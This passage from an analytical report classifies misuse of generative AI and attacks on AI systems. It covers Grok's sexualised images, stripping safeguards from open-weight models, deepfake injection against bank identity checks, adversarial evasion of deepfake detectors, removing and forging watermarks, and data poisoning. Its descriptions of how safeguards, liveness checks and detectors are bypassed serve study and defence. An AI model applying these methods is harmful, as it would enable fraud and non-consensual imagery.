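X's response shows how quickly the same act can change category. On 8 January it limited image generation on X to paying users. The following week it said nobody could use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing "such as bikinis". From then on, getting such a picture from the account meant circumventing a restriction. But Conger and colleagues found that the limits didn't extend to Grok's own app or website, where people could still generate sexual content in private. A request that was potentially an attack when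 made to the X account was therefore still ordinary use on the app or website.

The X account also kept producing pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A user who asked for a leotard after failing to get a bikini may have been getting around the restriction or just asking for something X still allowed. Under NIST's definition, the distinction depends on what X meant to forbid and whether the user was deliberately circumventing it, neither of which is visible in the request.

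Regulators investigated whether the images broke local laws and showed little interest in whether anyone had defeated a safeguard. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened such investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Ofcom (2026) published an update on its investigation in October.

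The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act was still open in early December. The act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports under the act had assessed Grok, the chatbot on its platform, as a risk. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

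The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects reports of harm involving AI. One entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), classifies the episode as an AI incident because of the harm to the people depicted. An AI system wrote the entry, and it doesn't represent the OECD's official views, but it shows how classifying by harm changes the result. All four pictures of the colleague could qualify for the monitor, although only two of the people who made them attacked an AI system in NIST's sense.

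### Altered models and purpose-built tools

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters for anyone to download and have no control over the copies, whereas the operator of a hosted service can update its filters every day. ETSI warns that other people can usually modify open-weight models, including by removing the original developer's safeguards.

Vassilev and colleagues include this under fine-tuning circumvention. The attacker needs what they call model control, the ability to change the parameters, either in a downloaded copy or through a service that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model. The hosted version fits their definition easily because the supplier still owns the system and has restricted its use. Ownership of a downloaded copy is less clear. Removing the safeguards circumvents the owner's restrictions if the owner is the developer who trained the model, but if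 the owner is the person who now runs it, that person has only changed the settings on their own system. NIST's inclusion of open weights implies that the developer is the owner, although the developer can't detect or stop what happens to the copy.

The label also applies to very little of the misuse that follows. If one person removes a model's safeguards and uploads the altered version, and a thousand others download it and make fake nudes, only the first person has carried out an attack. The others ask a model for something it no longer refuses to produce, as Grok's users did.

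People can also add abilities to a model. ETSI suggests that developers leave nude images or pictures of celebrities out of the training data, so that the model is worse at producing sexual deepfakes. Someone who downloads the model can then train it on the omitted material. It is debatable whether this circumvents a restriction. The developer clearly intended to limit what the model could do, but the limit comes from missing training data, so there is no refusal or filter to defeat.

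ETSI notes that some developers deliberately design tools to cause harm, such as "nudify" apps, which undress people in photographs. Using one does not count as misuse enablement, because the user is doing what the app's owner intended. The same would be true of a voice-cloning tool that a criminal group built for fraud. Threat taxonomies classify interference with a system's intended function as an attack even when that function is abusive, so flooding a nudify app with requests until it stopped working would be an attack on its availability.

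An attack may still take place out of the user's sight. If the app's developer rents a mainstream image model and bypasses its safeguards, the developer attacks the model's supplier each time a customer uploads a photograph, though the customer sees only a button. The supplier then has an attack to investigate. There would be no such attack if the developer had used their own unrestricted model.

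### How often misuse needs circumvention

The best-known early evidence comes from *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), in which researchers at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google analysed about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024. In most of them, people exploited easily available capabilities that took little technical skill to use, rather than attacking the models themselves.

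Those figures are based on media reports, which may differ from what people did. Journalists notice fakes of celebrities and politicians, and they often can't find out how somebody made a picture. A successful jailbreak may therefore look like ordinary use in a press report. The bias may also run the other way, since journalists are more likely to report a clever new jailbreak than yet another fake nude.

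The Grok figures are newer and count images instead of news stories. They cover one service during a period when its safeguards were unusually weak, so they show how much misuse can happen without circumvention, but not what share of all misuse needs it. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. Grok's account posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The difference is enormous, although the two aren't directly comparable because a video takes more work than a still image.

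Conger and colleagues also report that the number of images fell significantly once X limited the feature to paying users. Subscribing isn't hard, so much of the earlier misuse seems to have depended on the feature being free and effortless. But some users may have moved to Grok's app and website, where outsiders couldn't count their images.

ETSI notes that openly available models are a common source of harmful images, but it gives no figures. Only some of those models had safeguards that users could remove. The evidence suggests that much harmful media falls outside NIST's misuse category, but nobody has measured how much.

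### Who decides what counts as an attack?

If two people send the same request to two image services and only one service has a filter, only the person using that service can be an attacker. Critics can reasonably object that this lets developers decide what counts as an attack. A company could eliminate misuse enablement on its service by removing every safeguard, and anyone who compared companies by the number of attacks would then rank the company with no safeguards as the safest.

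The standard reply is that security always depends on somebody's policy. The same copying operation can be a backup or a theft, depending on whether the file's owner allows it. Confidentiality also depends on someone deciding who is authorised. Counting attacks doesn't measure safety elsewhere in computing either, since a server with no password can't have its password stolen but isn't secure as a result. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions vary between models, and they classify only the ways of defeating those restrictions.

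This reply works for deciding what counts as an attack on a system, but it is less useful for deciding what to prevent. A company with a careless policy for its own files usually suffers the consequences itself, whereas much of the harm from a careless image generator policy falls on strangers, such as the colleague in the holiday photograph, who had no say in whether the service should have a filter. The reply also overlooks the difference between making a rule and building it into the system. Because of that difference, NIST's definition doesn't count Grok's users as attackers even when they broke X's policy.

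Lawmakers can take part of the decision away from developers. The AI Act's ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual content took effect in the EU on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers AI systems that were not built to make this material. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against it, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover (Faisal, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, 2026).

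Under the ban, a plain request to a hosted image service for the colleague's picture should no longer work. A user who wants the picture has to get past a safeguard, which counts as an attack. If companies comply, the number of recorded attacks could therefore rise while the number of victims falls.

Many of the Grok bikini pictures that the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted as sexualised might fall outside the ban. According to Faisal, the ban concerns realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. Tools built for nudification will also be difficult to remove. The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026).

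## Synthetic media aimed at AI systems

People make most deepfakes for other people to see, but some only have to get past software. When the fraudster opened an account with the finance director's cloned face, the bank's software accepted the face and no employee looked at it. Attackers can also aim synthetic media at deepfake detectors or slip it into a model's training data. The target in all these cases is an AI system, but the component that fails is often not the obvious one.

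### A remote identity check, step by step

Banks must verify their customers' identities, a duty known as "know your customer". When someone applies through a phone app, this usually happens without a meeting. In the capture step, the app films the applicant's face and photographs an identity document. A liveness check then judges whether the camera is filming a live person or a photograph, mask or recording. Passive checks only analyse the images, while active checks ask the applicant to move, for example by turning their head. Next, a face-matching model compares the face with the photograph on the document or on file, and the software checks that the document is genuine and agrees with the application. Finally, the system accepts the applicant, rejects them or refers the case to an employee.

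The face match and the liveness check can come in either order. Biometric Update's *ETSI's identity proofing standard is becoming more crucial* describes a process in which the face match comes first. The order makes little difference to a fraudster, who has to pass both.

In *Deepfake Points of Attack in Remote Identity Verification*, the Kantara Initiative, an industry association for digital identity, identifies seven points where deepfakes can enter the process.

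| Step | False media | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing the face | Deepfake shown to the camera | Presentation |
| Capturing the face | Deepfake fed into the capture software | Injection |
| Capturing the document | Physical document that is fake or carries a fake face | Presentation |
| Capturing the document | Fake image of a document fed into the software | Injection |
| Review by an employee | Fake webcam feed in a live video chat | Injection |
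| Comparing with stored data | Fake that the system accepted earlier and now uses as a reference | Either, at the earlier date |
| Comparing with stored data | Record that an insider has replaced with a fake | Tampering with records |

Most of the entry points are at capture, and later checks have to catch whatever came in there. A chip makes a passport harder to forge, because the software can confirm that the chip's data is authentic and compare the applicant's face with the photograph stored on it. A forger then gains nothing by replacing the printed photograph.

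But a chip doesn't help if the photograph was already false when the government issued the passport. Someone could apply with a morph, an image that blends two people's faces so that both can match it. In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/IEC 20059, a method for testing how well biometric systems resist such images. ISO (2025) gives enrolment with a morphed face as an example of a "multiple identity attack".

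### In front of the camera or behind it

In a presentation attack, a fraudster shows a false face, voice or document to the sensor, for example by playing a video on a tablet. In a biometric injection attack, which is unrelated to prompt injection, the fraudster sends the false media to the software, bypassing the sensor. ID Tech's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks* makes the same distinction.

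Biometric standards classify attacks by where the media enters the system, not by how it was made. A silicone mask and a deepfake shown on a screen are both presentation attacks. A deepfake and a stolen recording of the real customer are both injection attacks if they bypass the camera. This is convenient for banks, which often can't tell whether AI made a video, but it means "deepfake" isn't one of the standards' basic categories.

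ISO/IEC 30107 covers presentation attacks. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), also known as CEN/TS 18099, covers injection attacks and leaves the testing of presentation attacks to ISO. ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* lists ISO/IEC 25456, a planned international standard on injection attacks, as a working draft.

Injection is partly an ordinary computer security problem. Replacing a phone's camera feed exploits the app's trust in the phone, not anything a model has learned, so NIST would probably leave that part of the attack to conventional taxonomies. The other part, in which the video deceives a model, is closer to adversarial machine learning. ISO set up a joint group from its information security and biometrics committees for this reason, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. Older guidance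 fits injection less well. ISO/IEC 19792, a general standard for evaluating the security of biometric systems (revised last year; ISO, 2025), discusses presentation attacks but doesn't address requirements on databases or communication channels.

Injection is also easier to repeat than a presentation attack, which usually needs somebody to hold a mask or screen up to a camera each time. Experts quoted in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* consider injection far more scalable, because an attacker who has found a way to push false data into a system can keep doing so.

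Laboratories that test products against the CEN specification grade attacks by difficulty. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), an article sponsored by a testing laboratory, explains that they weight factors such as the time and expertise each attack requires. As deepfake tools become easier to use, an attack can drop to a lower grade, so lower levels of testing may come to include attacks once reserved for the highest level. The laboratory expects the ISO standard in 2027.

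### How MITRE records deepfakes

The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) divides the use of a deepfake against a machine into two techniques. Generate Deepfakes (AML.T0088) means using generative AI to make images, video, audio or text that appear authentic. The fake may imitate a real or invented person. Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) means deceiving the model. It includes the use of specially crafted data that a model misreads and deepfakes that fool "an AI model expecting authentic data".

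This arrangement lets MITRE place the same deepfake in different kinds of attack. The fraudster who clones the finance director's face uses Generate Deepfakes whether the target is the bank's app or a person on a video call, but only the attack on the app also involves Evade AI Model. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of countermeasures, is less helpful to defenders. Its pages on the two techniques, *Generate Deepfakes* and *Evade AI Model*, repeat the definitions but don't yet link the techniques to any of the digital objects that D3FEND uses to match attacks with defences.

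The most publicised example in ATLAS comes from iProov, a company that sells identity verification. In a 2024 exercise, its red team collected a person's photographs and personal details, made a live video with that person's face, and fed it to a financial app in place of the phone's camera feed. The app accepted it. MITRE classifies making the video as AI Attack Staging and deceiving the app as Initial Access, because passing the check gave the team an account. The last step, financial harm to the victim, is hypothetical.

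According to its data, MITRE added the case on 7 November 2025, and iProov (2025) announced it in December. iProov ran the exercise itself, and MITRE's entry cites no outside report of it, although the announcement calls the publication "independent, third-party validation". *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) adds that the team worked in a test environment with a simulated application. None of the three accounts gives the number of attempts or the success rate, so the exercise shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

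The accounts also disagree on two points. MITRE reports that the team authenticated as the victim, while iProov calls the identity "fictitious". The difference matters because a real person whose name is on a fraudulent account is a second victim. MITRE also reports that the attack got past both passive and active liveness checks, but in its announcement iProov describes active checks as "particularly vulnerable". iProov also advises companies to choose suppliers that have passed tests against the CEN specification. This advice may be good, but iProov has a commercial interest in it.

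Evidence of the threat also comes from sources other than iProov. ATLAS includes a tool, found on sale to criminals in 2024, that makes a fake identity document and a matching selfie video. MITRE classifies this as an incident, although its account describes how a criminal could use the tool, without reporting a particular theft. In an older case, which began in 2018, two people in China hijacked the camera feed of a facial recognition service to get into a government tax system, and collected $77 million by sending fraudulent invoices.

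### Is a deepfake evasion?

MITRE treats a deepfake that gets past a biometric check as evasion, and NIST gives deepfakes as a real-world example of it. But researchers usually study evasion with adversarial examples, which make a model misread its input. In the version used by Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, the attacker starts with an image *x* and looks for an alteration δ that solves

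maximise loss(*x* + δ), where no pixel value changes by more than ε.

The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the limit ε is supposed to keep the picture recognisable. The model's answer changes even though the picture still shows the same thing.

Unlike an adversarial example, a deepfake changes what the picture shows, and the face-matching model compares it correctly. The model checks whether two images show the same face, and with a good deepfake of the finance director, they do. The bank, however, uses the result to decide whether the director is the person applying. Even a model that never made a mistake in comparing faces, and so could not be fooled by any adversarial example, would still accept a good deepfake.

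MITRE files both kinds of case under Evade AI Model.

| Case in ATLAS | What the system received | Did the face-matching model misread it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test by MITRE's red team | A printed pattern, optimised by computer, in the camera's view | Yes, it identified the wrong person |
| Test by iProov's red team | Live video with the victim's face | No, the face did resemble the victim's |
| Tool on sale to criminals | Fake document and fake selfie video with the same face | No, the two faces did match |
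| Fraud against the identity service ID.me | Forged licence and selfie of the same man in the same wig | No, both pictures showed him |

The man in the last case used no AI. He used forged licences that combined other people's names with photographs of himself, so the face match was correct every time. He filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California and received at least $3.4 million. The tool sold to criminals works similarly, and its user doesn't have to imitate anybody. Kantara Initiative's *Current threats and attack vectors* includes realistic faces of nonexistent people among the deepfakes used against identity checks. MITRE's category therefore seems to mean getting past a system that relies on a model, whether or not the model makes a mistake.

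Deepfakes can still count as evasion under a narrower definition that requires a model to make a mistake. The liveness check is meant to tell a live person from an imitation, and it wrongly classified iProov's video as live. The team therefore evaded the liveness model but not the face-matching model. The attack can count as evasion even if the developers trained the liveness model to recognise masks and screens and never considered injected video. In that case the model may have worked as designed, but so does a spam filter that has never seen a spammer's new trick, and security researchers have long counted such tricks as evasion.

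A deepfake is therefore best described as evasion of the liveness component of the identity check. If there is no liveness check, no model has failed, and the fault is in the system's design. A bank that retrains its face-matching model to resist adversarial examples will be no safer from deepfakes, because that model wasn't the one that failed. It would do better to improve the liveness check or make sure the video comes from the phone's camera. Cameras could sign their output cryptographically, but the experts quoted by Biometric Update don't expect this to become mandatory soon.

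### Error rates

Because face matching and attack detection are separate tasks, ISO's standards on biometric testing measure them separately.

| Error rate | Who is trying to pass | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | An impostor who shows their own face | Share of comparisons that the model wrongly accepts |
| False non-match rate | The genuine customer | Share of comparisons that the model wrongly rejects |
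| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | Someone with a mask, deepfake or other false item | Share of attacks that the detector takes for genuine |
| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | The genuine customer | Share of genuine attempts that the detector takes for attacks |

A supplier can truthfully advertise a very low false match rate for a system that accepts nearly every deepfake, because testers measure that rate using impostors who don't try to look like anyone else. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), the share of attacks that a detector wrongly classifies as genuine, is more relevant, but it depends on which attacks are tested. The ISO standard requires a separate APCER for each type of attack because an average could hide a detector's failure to stop any deepfakes if it stopped every paper mask.

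Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, of which 100 are deepfakes good enough to pass the face match. Its detector has an APCER of 5% and a BPCER of 2%. For simplicity, the face-matching model never rejects a genuine customer.

| Applicants | Accepted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Genuine customers | 9,702 | 198 | 9,900 |
| All | 9,707 | 293 | 10,000 |

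The detector reduces the number of frauds from 100 to 5, but it also refuses 198 honest applicants. About two-thirds of the people it refuses are honest, even though its error rate is lower for honest people than for attacks, because there are 99 times as many honest applicants as fraudulent ones. If only 10 of the 10,000 applications were deepfakes, about 95% of the refusals would be mistakes.

The detector prevents 95 frauds but causes 198 wrongful refusals, so the bank benefits if a fraud costs it more than about twice as much as refusing an honest customer (198 ÷ 95 ≈ 2.1). Honest customers may not consider it worthwhile, since they gain little from the frauds prevented and some of them can't open an account. The bank can adjust how strict the detector is, but catching more deepfakes normally means refusing more genuine people.

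A 5% error rate also offers less protection against an attacker who can try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts will succeed is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, and the bank might notice them. But the calculation still shows why the same error rate is more worrying for injection, which attackers can automate, than for a person holding up a mask.

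Many banks would send the 293 refused applications to an employee instead of rejecting them. This would help honest applicants, but it would also give fraudsters a second chance in a live video chat, which is one of Kantara's entry points. However, the World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) warns that remote checks also give attackers more opportunities when they are entirely automated or unsupervised.

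### Attacks on deepfake detectors

An attacker can also alter a deepfake to make a deepfake detector classify it as a real image. There is much less doubt about how to categorise this attack, because the detector is a predictive model and the alteration makes it misclassify its input. In NIST's terms, this is evasion during deployment that violates integrity.

Eddoubi and colleagues tested how well detectors of AI-generated images withstand adversarial attacks. They took 4,800 real photographs and 19,200 images from four image generators, then altered all 24,000 with three attack methods at three strengths, which produced 216,000 adversarial images. The attacks targeted seven detectors at once so that the images might also fool detectors the attacker had never seen.

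The researchers scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a random AI-generated image as more suspicious than a random real one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score of 0 means the detector always rates the real image as more suspicious, which is possible here because they altered the real photographs too.

When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the seven detectors' scores fell from 0.73–0.99 to 0.05 or less at medium strength. In a more realistic test, the researchers attacked each detector using only the other six, and the scores fell to 0.02–0.36. They also tried the finished images on five recent detectors that other researchers had trained.

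| Detector | Score on unaltered images | Score on altered images, medium strength |
|---|---|---|
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 |

All five detectors got worse, but by very different amounts. Random noise of the same maximum size did much less damage than the deliberate alterations, so poor image quality alone doesn't explain the decline. In one demonstration, a commercial detector rated a well-known fake image as fake with 70% confidence. After the researchers altered the image, using a different detector to guide the changes, the commercial detector rated it as real with 91% confidence.

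These results don't mean that any deepfake can pass any detector unnoticed. The researchers don't describe their alterations as imperceptible, and at medium strength they measured clear changes to the structure of the images. They also saved the images without lossy compression, which social networks usually apply and which could weaken the attack. The test used whole generated scenes rather than face swaps, so it provides little direct evidence about identity checks. Failing the test shows that a detector is not robust, but a detector that passes could still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it.

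Two of the detectors that the researchers examined, as originally published, did slightly worse than guessing even on images that had not been altered to fool them. One improved from 0.46 to 0.99 after they retrained it on similar material. For a newspaper that relies on such a detector, an unfamiliar image generator may be as big a problem as an adversary, but NIST's taxonomy covers only the adversary.

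An attacker may also try to make a detector label a real photograph as fake, as a politician caught on camera might want. This is evasion just as much as hiding a deepfake is, even though the attacker uses no deepfake.

### Removing and forging watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal in an image that software can detect, for example to show that AI made the image. Some laws require generated media to carry such marks. Developers can add a watermark to a finished image or build it into the process of generating one. Either way, it is useful only if a detector can read it, and attackers can interfere with detection in two ways. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) defines a removal attack as one that makes the detector miss the mark or extract the wrong information from it. A forgery attack makes the detector find a mark on an image that never had one.

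The largest comparison so far, *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), tested 32 watermarking methods against 34 attacks. Of these methods, 26 mark finished images and 6 are built into image generators. The tests used 1,000 images from each of two collections and involved more than 2.8 million processed images. The main measure was the share of marked images that the detector still recognised when set to wrongly flag at most one in 10,000 unmarked images.

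No watermarking method survived every alteration. Many modern watermarks survived moderate compression, blurring, changes in brightness and slight cropping, but many of them failed when the image was at an odd angle. The most damaging attacks used another generative model to redraw the picture, which replaced most of the hidden signal along with the original pixels. Watermarks built in during generation survived redrawing much better. Adding a second watermark by the same method usually erased the first, although some methods that depend on a secret key resisted this when the second watermark used a different key.

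Other researchers have obtained both better and worse results.

| Study | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *SERUM* (2026) | Four removal attacks | Detector still found more than 99% of marks |
| *SERUM* | Two stronger versions of removal attacks | 88.5% and 90.8% |
| *SERUM* | The most destructive attack | 58.2% |
| *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) | Removal from images with four existing watermarks | Detectors did worse than guessing |
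| The same study | Forgery, using one leaked image | Detectors almost always took the forgeries for marked images |

*SERUM* tests its own watermark and allows false alarms on 1% of unmarked images, a hundred times the rate Abud and colleagues allowed. A detector finds more marks under this more lenient setting, so the figures aren't comparable. The two other studies also seem to disagree about Gaussian Shading. Abud and colleagues found it among the most robust methods when a model redraws the image, but the removal attack in the other study defeated it and three other methods. A watermark's robustness depends on which attacks the testers include, and new attacks keep appearing.

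Whether removing or forging a watermark counts as an attack on AI depends slightly on the detector. Most newer watermarks are read by a trained neural network, so removing or forging one is ordinary evasion. Some older methods use fixed mathematical tests that don't learn from data, and NIST's definition of adversarial machine learning wouldn't cover attacks on those. NIST's index of attacks has no separate entry for watermarks, but attacks on the trained detectors can reasonably be classified as evasion.

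A forged watermark can make genuine media appear AI-made, which is the reverse of the usual worry about synthetic media. For example, if a crime victim photographs the criminal and the criminal adds a forged watermark to the photo, detection software will label genuine evidence as AI-made. This causes harm because people trust the detector.

### Synthetic media in training data

Synthetic media can also affect a model before anyone uses it. Suppose a company trains a liveness detector on examples from the public, and a fraudster submits deepfakes labelled as videos of real people. A detector trained on them may later accept similar fakes. This is ordinary data poisoning, and the only new part is how easily the fraudster can produce the material. According to MITRE's entry for the technique, revised in July 2026, the resulting behaviour can persist in a trained model after the poisoned data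 is gone.

Some contamination is a side effect of another attack. If the bank in the worked example regularly retrains its detector on accepted applications, the five deepfakes it missed will enter the training data as examples of genuine customers. The attacker wanted an account and may not have known that the bank would retrain the detector. Since NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, this would still be evasion, not poisoning, even though it could affect the next version of the model in much the same way. The bank can limit the damage by removing accounts found to be fraudulent from the training data before it retrains.

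Some artists alter training data because developers have trained image generators on their work without asking, and the models can then imitate their style. Researchers at the University of Chicago released two free programs for this purpose, Glaze and Nightshade. Glaze makes small changes to a picture so that a model trained on it learns a different style. Nightshade is more aggressive and alters pictures so that a model learns the wrong meaning for a word, for instance by associating "dog" with images of cats. Nightshade's developers reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt a leading image generator's response to a chosen prompt.

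Both programs fit the definition of poisoning, and they resemble the clean-label kind because the altered picture still matches its caption to a human viewer. An altered painting isn't a deepfake, since nobody is passing it off as something it isn't. NIST's categories make no exception for attackers with good reasons, so the cartoonist who gets past a filter also falls under its misuse category.

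The artist would say that the asset to protect is the painting, and that the alteration is a security control. On this view, the attacker is the developer who copies the painting, or who first removes the alteration with software, as other researchers have shown is possible. The disagreement is about whose property the classification should protect, so examining the picture can't settle it. A taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, by definition, treats the developer's system as the asset. ETSI comes closer to the artist's view in its report on generative AI, which covers "purposeful data poisoning" in the chapter on intellectual property rather than the chapter on harmful impacts.

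Synthetic media can also get into training data without an attacker. Developers collect much of this data from the internet, which now contains many AI-generated pictures and texts. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and found that the later models gradually lost the rarer features of the original data, an effect known as model collapse. In one example, a ninth-generation language model responded to a passage about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits.

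That experiment was harsher than normal practice because each generation's output largely replaced the original data. In another 2024 paper, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models didn't collapse if each generation's synthetic data was added to the real data instead of replacing it. Developers also use synthetic examples deliberately, with good results when they can check the quality of the examples. Contamination is thus a problem of careless collection more than of synthetic media itself. When no adversary is involved, it falls outside NIST's taxonomy.

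The categories share some defences. Keeping records of where data came from helps against poisoning, artists' alterations and accidental contamination, even if the developer doesn't know anyone's motive. A developer can also use watermarks to filter AI-generated pictures out of a collection, but an attacker who can forge watermarks could make the filter discard real photographs, and an attacker who can remove them could get synthetic pictures through.

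## Synthetic media aimed at people

One fraudster used a company director's cloned face on a video call to the finance department. The fraudster had to convince only a clerk, so there was no model to evade or poison. Criminals also use cloned voices and faces to obtain passwords and to apply for jobs under false identities. NIST's taxonomy has no category for these attacks, but some security catalogues list them.

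### The Arup fraud

The video-call case closely resembles a real fraud against Arup, a British design and engineering firm. In January 2024, an employee in the finance department of its Hong Kong office received a phishing message, according to the South China Morning Post. The message appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain and concerned a "confidential transaction". Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first.

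The employee then joined a video conference with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and put the earlier suspicions aside. Police told a Hong Kong broadcaster that the criminals had made the deepfakes from publicly available video and audio, Business Insider reports.

According to Dezeen, the fake officer asked for 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts, and the employee made them all. The transfers totalled HK$200 million (US$25.6 million). The employee discovered the fraud only after contacting headquarters. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reports that all the money was gone by the time police received a report on 29 January.

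Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* reports that Arup's internal systems remained secure, so the criminals apparently didn't need to break into them. The weakness seems to have been a payment routine that allowed 15 transfers on the basis of one video call. The call to headquarters would have prevented the loss if the employee had made it before the first transfer.

### Passwords and job interviews

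A cloned voice can also help an attacker get into a computer network. MITRE cites a case in its ATLAS data in which an attacker used one to compromise the cloud services of Retool, a software company. In such an attack, the attacker first deceives an employee, then carries out an ordinary intrusion with a stolen password or code.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes job applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews. Their lip movements may not match their speech, or the interviewer may hear a cough that doesn't match the video. These applicants generally want access to the employer's private network rather than a salary. If they are hired, the employer gives them login credentials, so there may be no break-in for security staff to detect.

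### What the official figures count

The FBI's report, released in April 2026, also contains the latest official US loss figures. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that included AI-related information. Reported losses in these complaints totalled $893 million, about 4% of all losses reported to the centre that year.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses from that crime |
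|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance scams | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

The total covers more than deepfakes. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of it, and the criminals behind it use AI to hold thousands of text conversations as well as to fake celebrity endorsements. The FBI doesn't separate these two uses. It does give a figure for "distress" scams, in which the caller uses a cloned voice to imitate a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to them.

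The breakdown is also incomplete, because the crime types the FBI lists for AI-related complaints add up to only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million. The FBI's tables for older victims show that it didn't record the AI-related label in 2023 or 2024, so the new figures can't show whether losses are rising.

SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a news article, calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The FBI notes that total investment fraud losses were far higher than the AI-related part, and concludes that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. This is plausible, but the gap doesn't prove it, because the same gap would appear if most fraudsters didn't use AI. Some victims may also blame AI for a call that a human impersonator made. The figures also don't show how much of the money criminals would have stolen anyway with older methods.

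The category closest to the Arup fraud is business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money. Arup's loss was about 85% as large as all the AI-related losses in this category in 2025. One more fraud of that size would have nearly doubled the AI-related total, so a company can't learn much about its own risk from a single year's figure.

### How well people detect deepfakes

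In experiments, people asked whether a recording is real have often done only slightly better than guessing, which would be right about half the time. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) cites a 2024 review by Diel and colleagues that combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5% overall and 62% for audio.

Recent studies have found higher accuracy, but participants still made many mistakes. In an online game, Müller and Choong played people single clips of speech and asked whether each was real or fake. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) tested the same judgement with videos. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) used a task closer to the clerk's, asking participants whether the speaker in a video was the person named.

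| Study | Sample | Correct on fakes | Correct on real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong (audio) | 1,768 people, 35,532 judgements | 71.2% | 64.1% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (video) | About 195 people, 780 judgements | 72% | 79% |
| *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (video) | 24 people | 73.3% | 88% |

All three studies found that people miss more than a quarter of fakes. The results for real recordings vary much more. In a similar listening test in 2021, 472 people correctly identified 72.7% of real clips and 72.9% of fake ones. Since then, accuracy on fakes has hardly changed, while accuracy on real speech has fallen by almost nine percentage points. Müller and Choong interpret this as growing distrust of genuine recordings. However, the two tests used different collections of audio, which may explain part of the fall.

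Listeners recognised only 61.3% of the fakes made with commercial voice services, compared with 75.4% of those made with an older type of speech generator. Criminals can easily obtain commercial services, so the stable average probably overstates how well people would recognise a real fraudster's fakes.

Laboratory accuracy may be misleading in other ways. Participants know that some recordings are fake, but a clerk on a routine call has no such warning. The clerk can, however, notice an odd request or ask a question, which participants can't do with a short clip. Müller and Choong's participants also chose to play the game, and the software showed them the hardest fakes more often.

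People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have judged a video correctly. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, participants were almost equally confident about real videos and deepfakes, but made more mistakes with the deepfakes. Paying closer attention may not help much either. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), people who only had to listen were right 68% of the time, and those who also had a second task were right 66%.

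### Training, call-backs and second approvals

Practice helps a little. Müller and Choong's participants learned the right answer after every clip. Their accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15. It stopped improving after about 20 rounds. Some of that gain may have come from weaker players giving up. If training improved staff's detection of fakes by the same four percentage points, they would catch one more fake in every 25.

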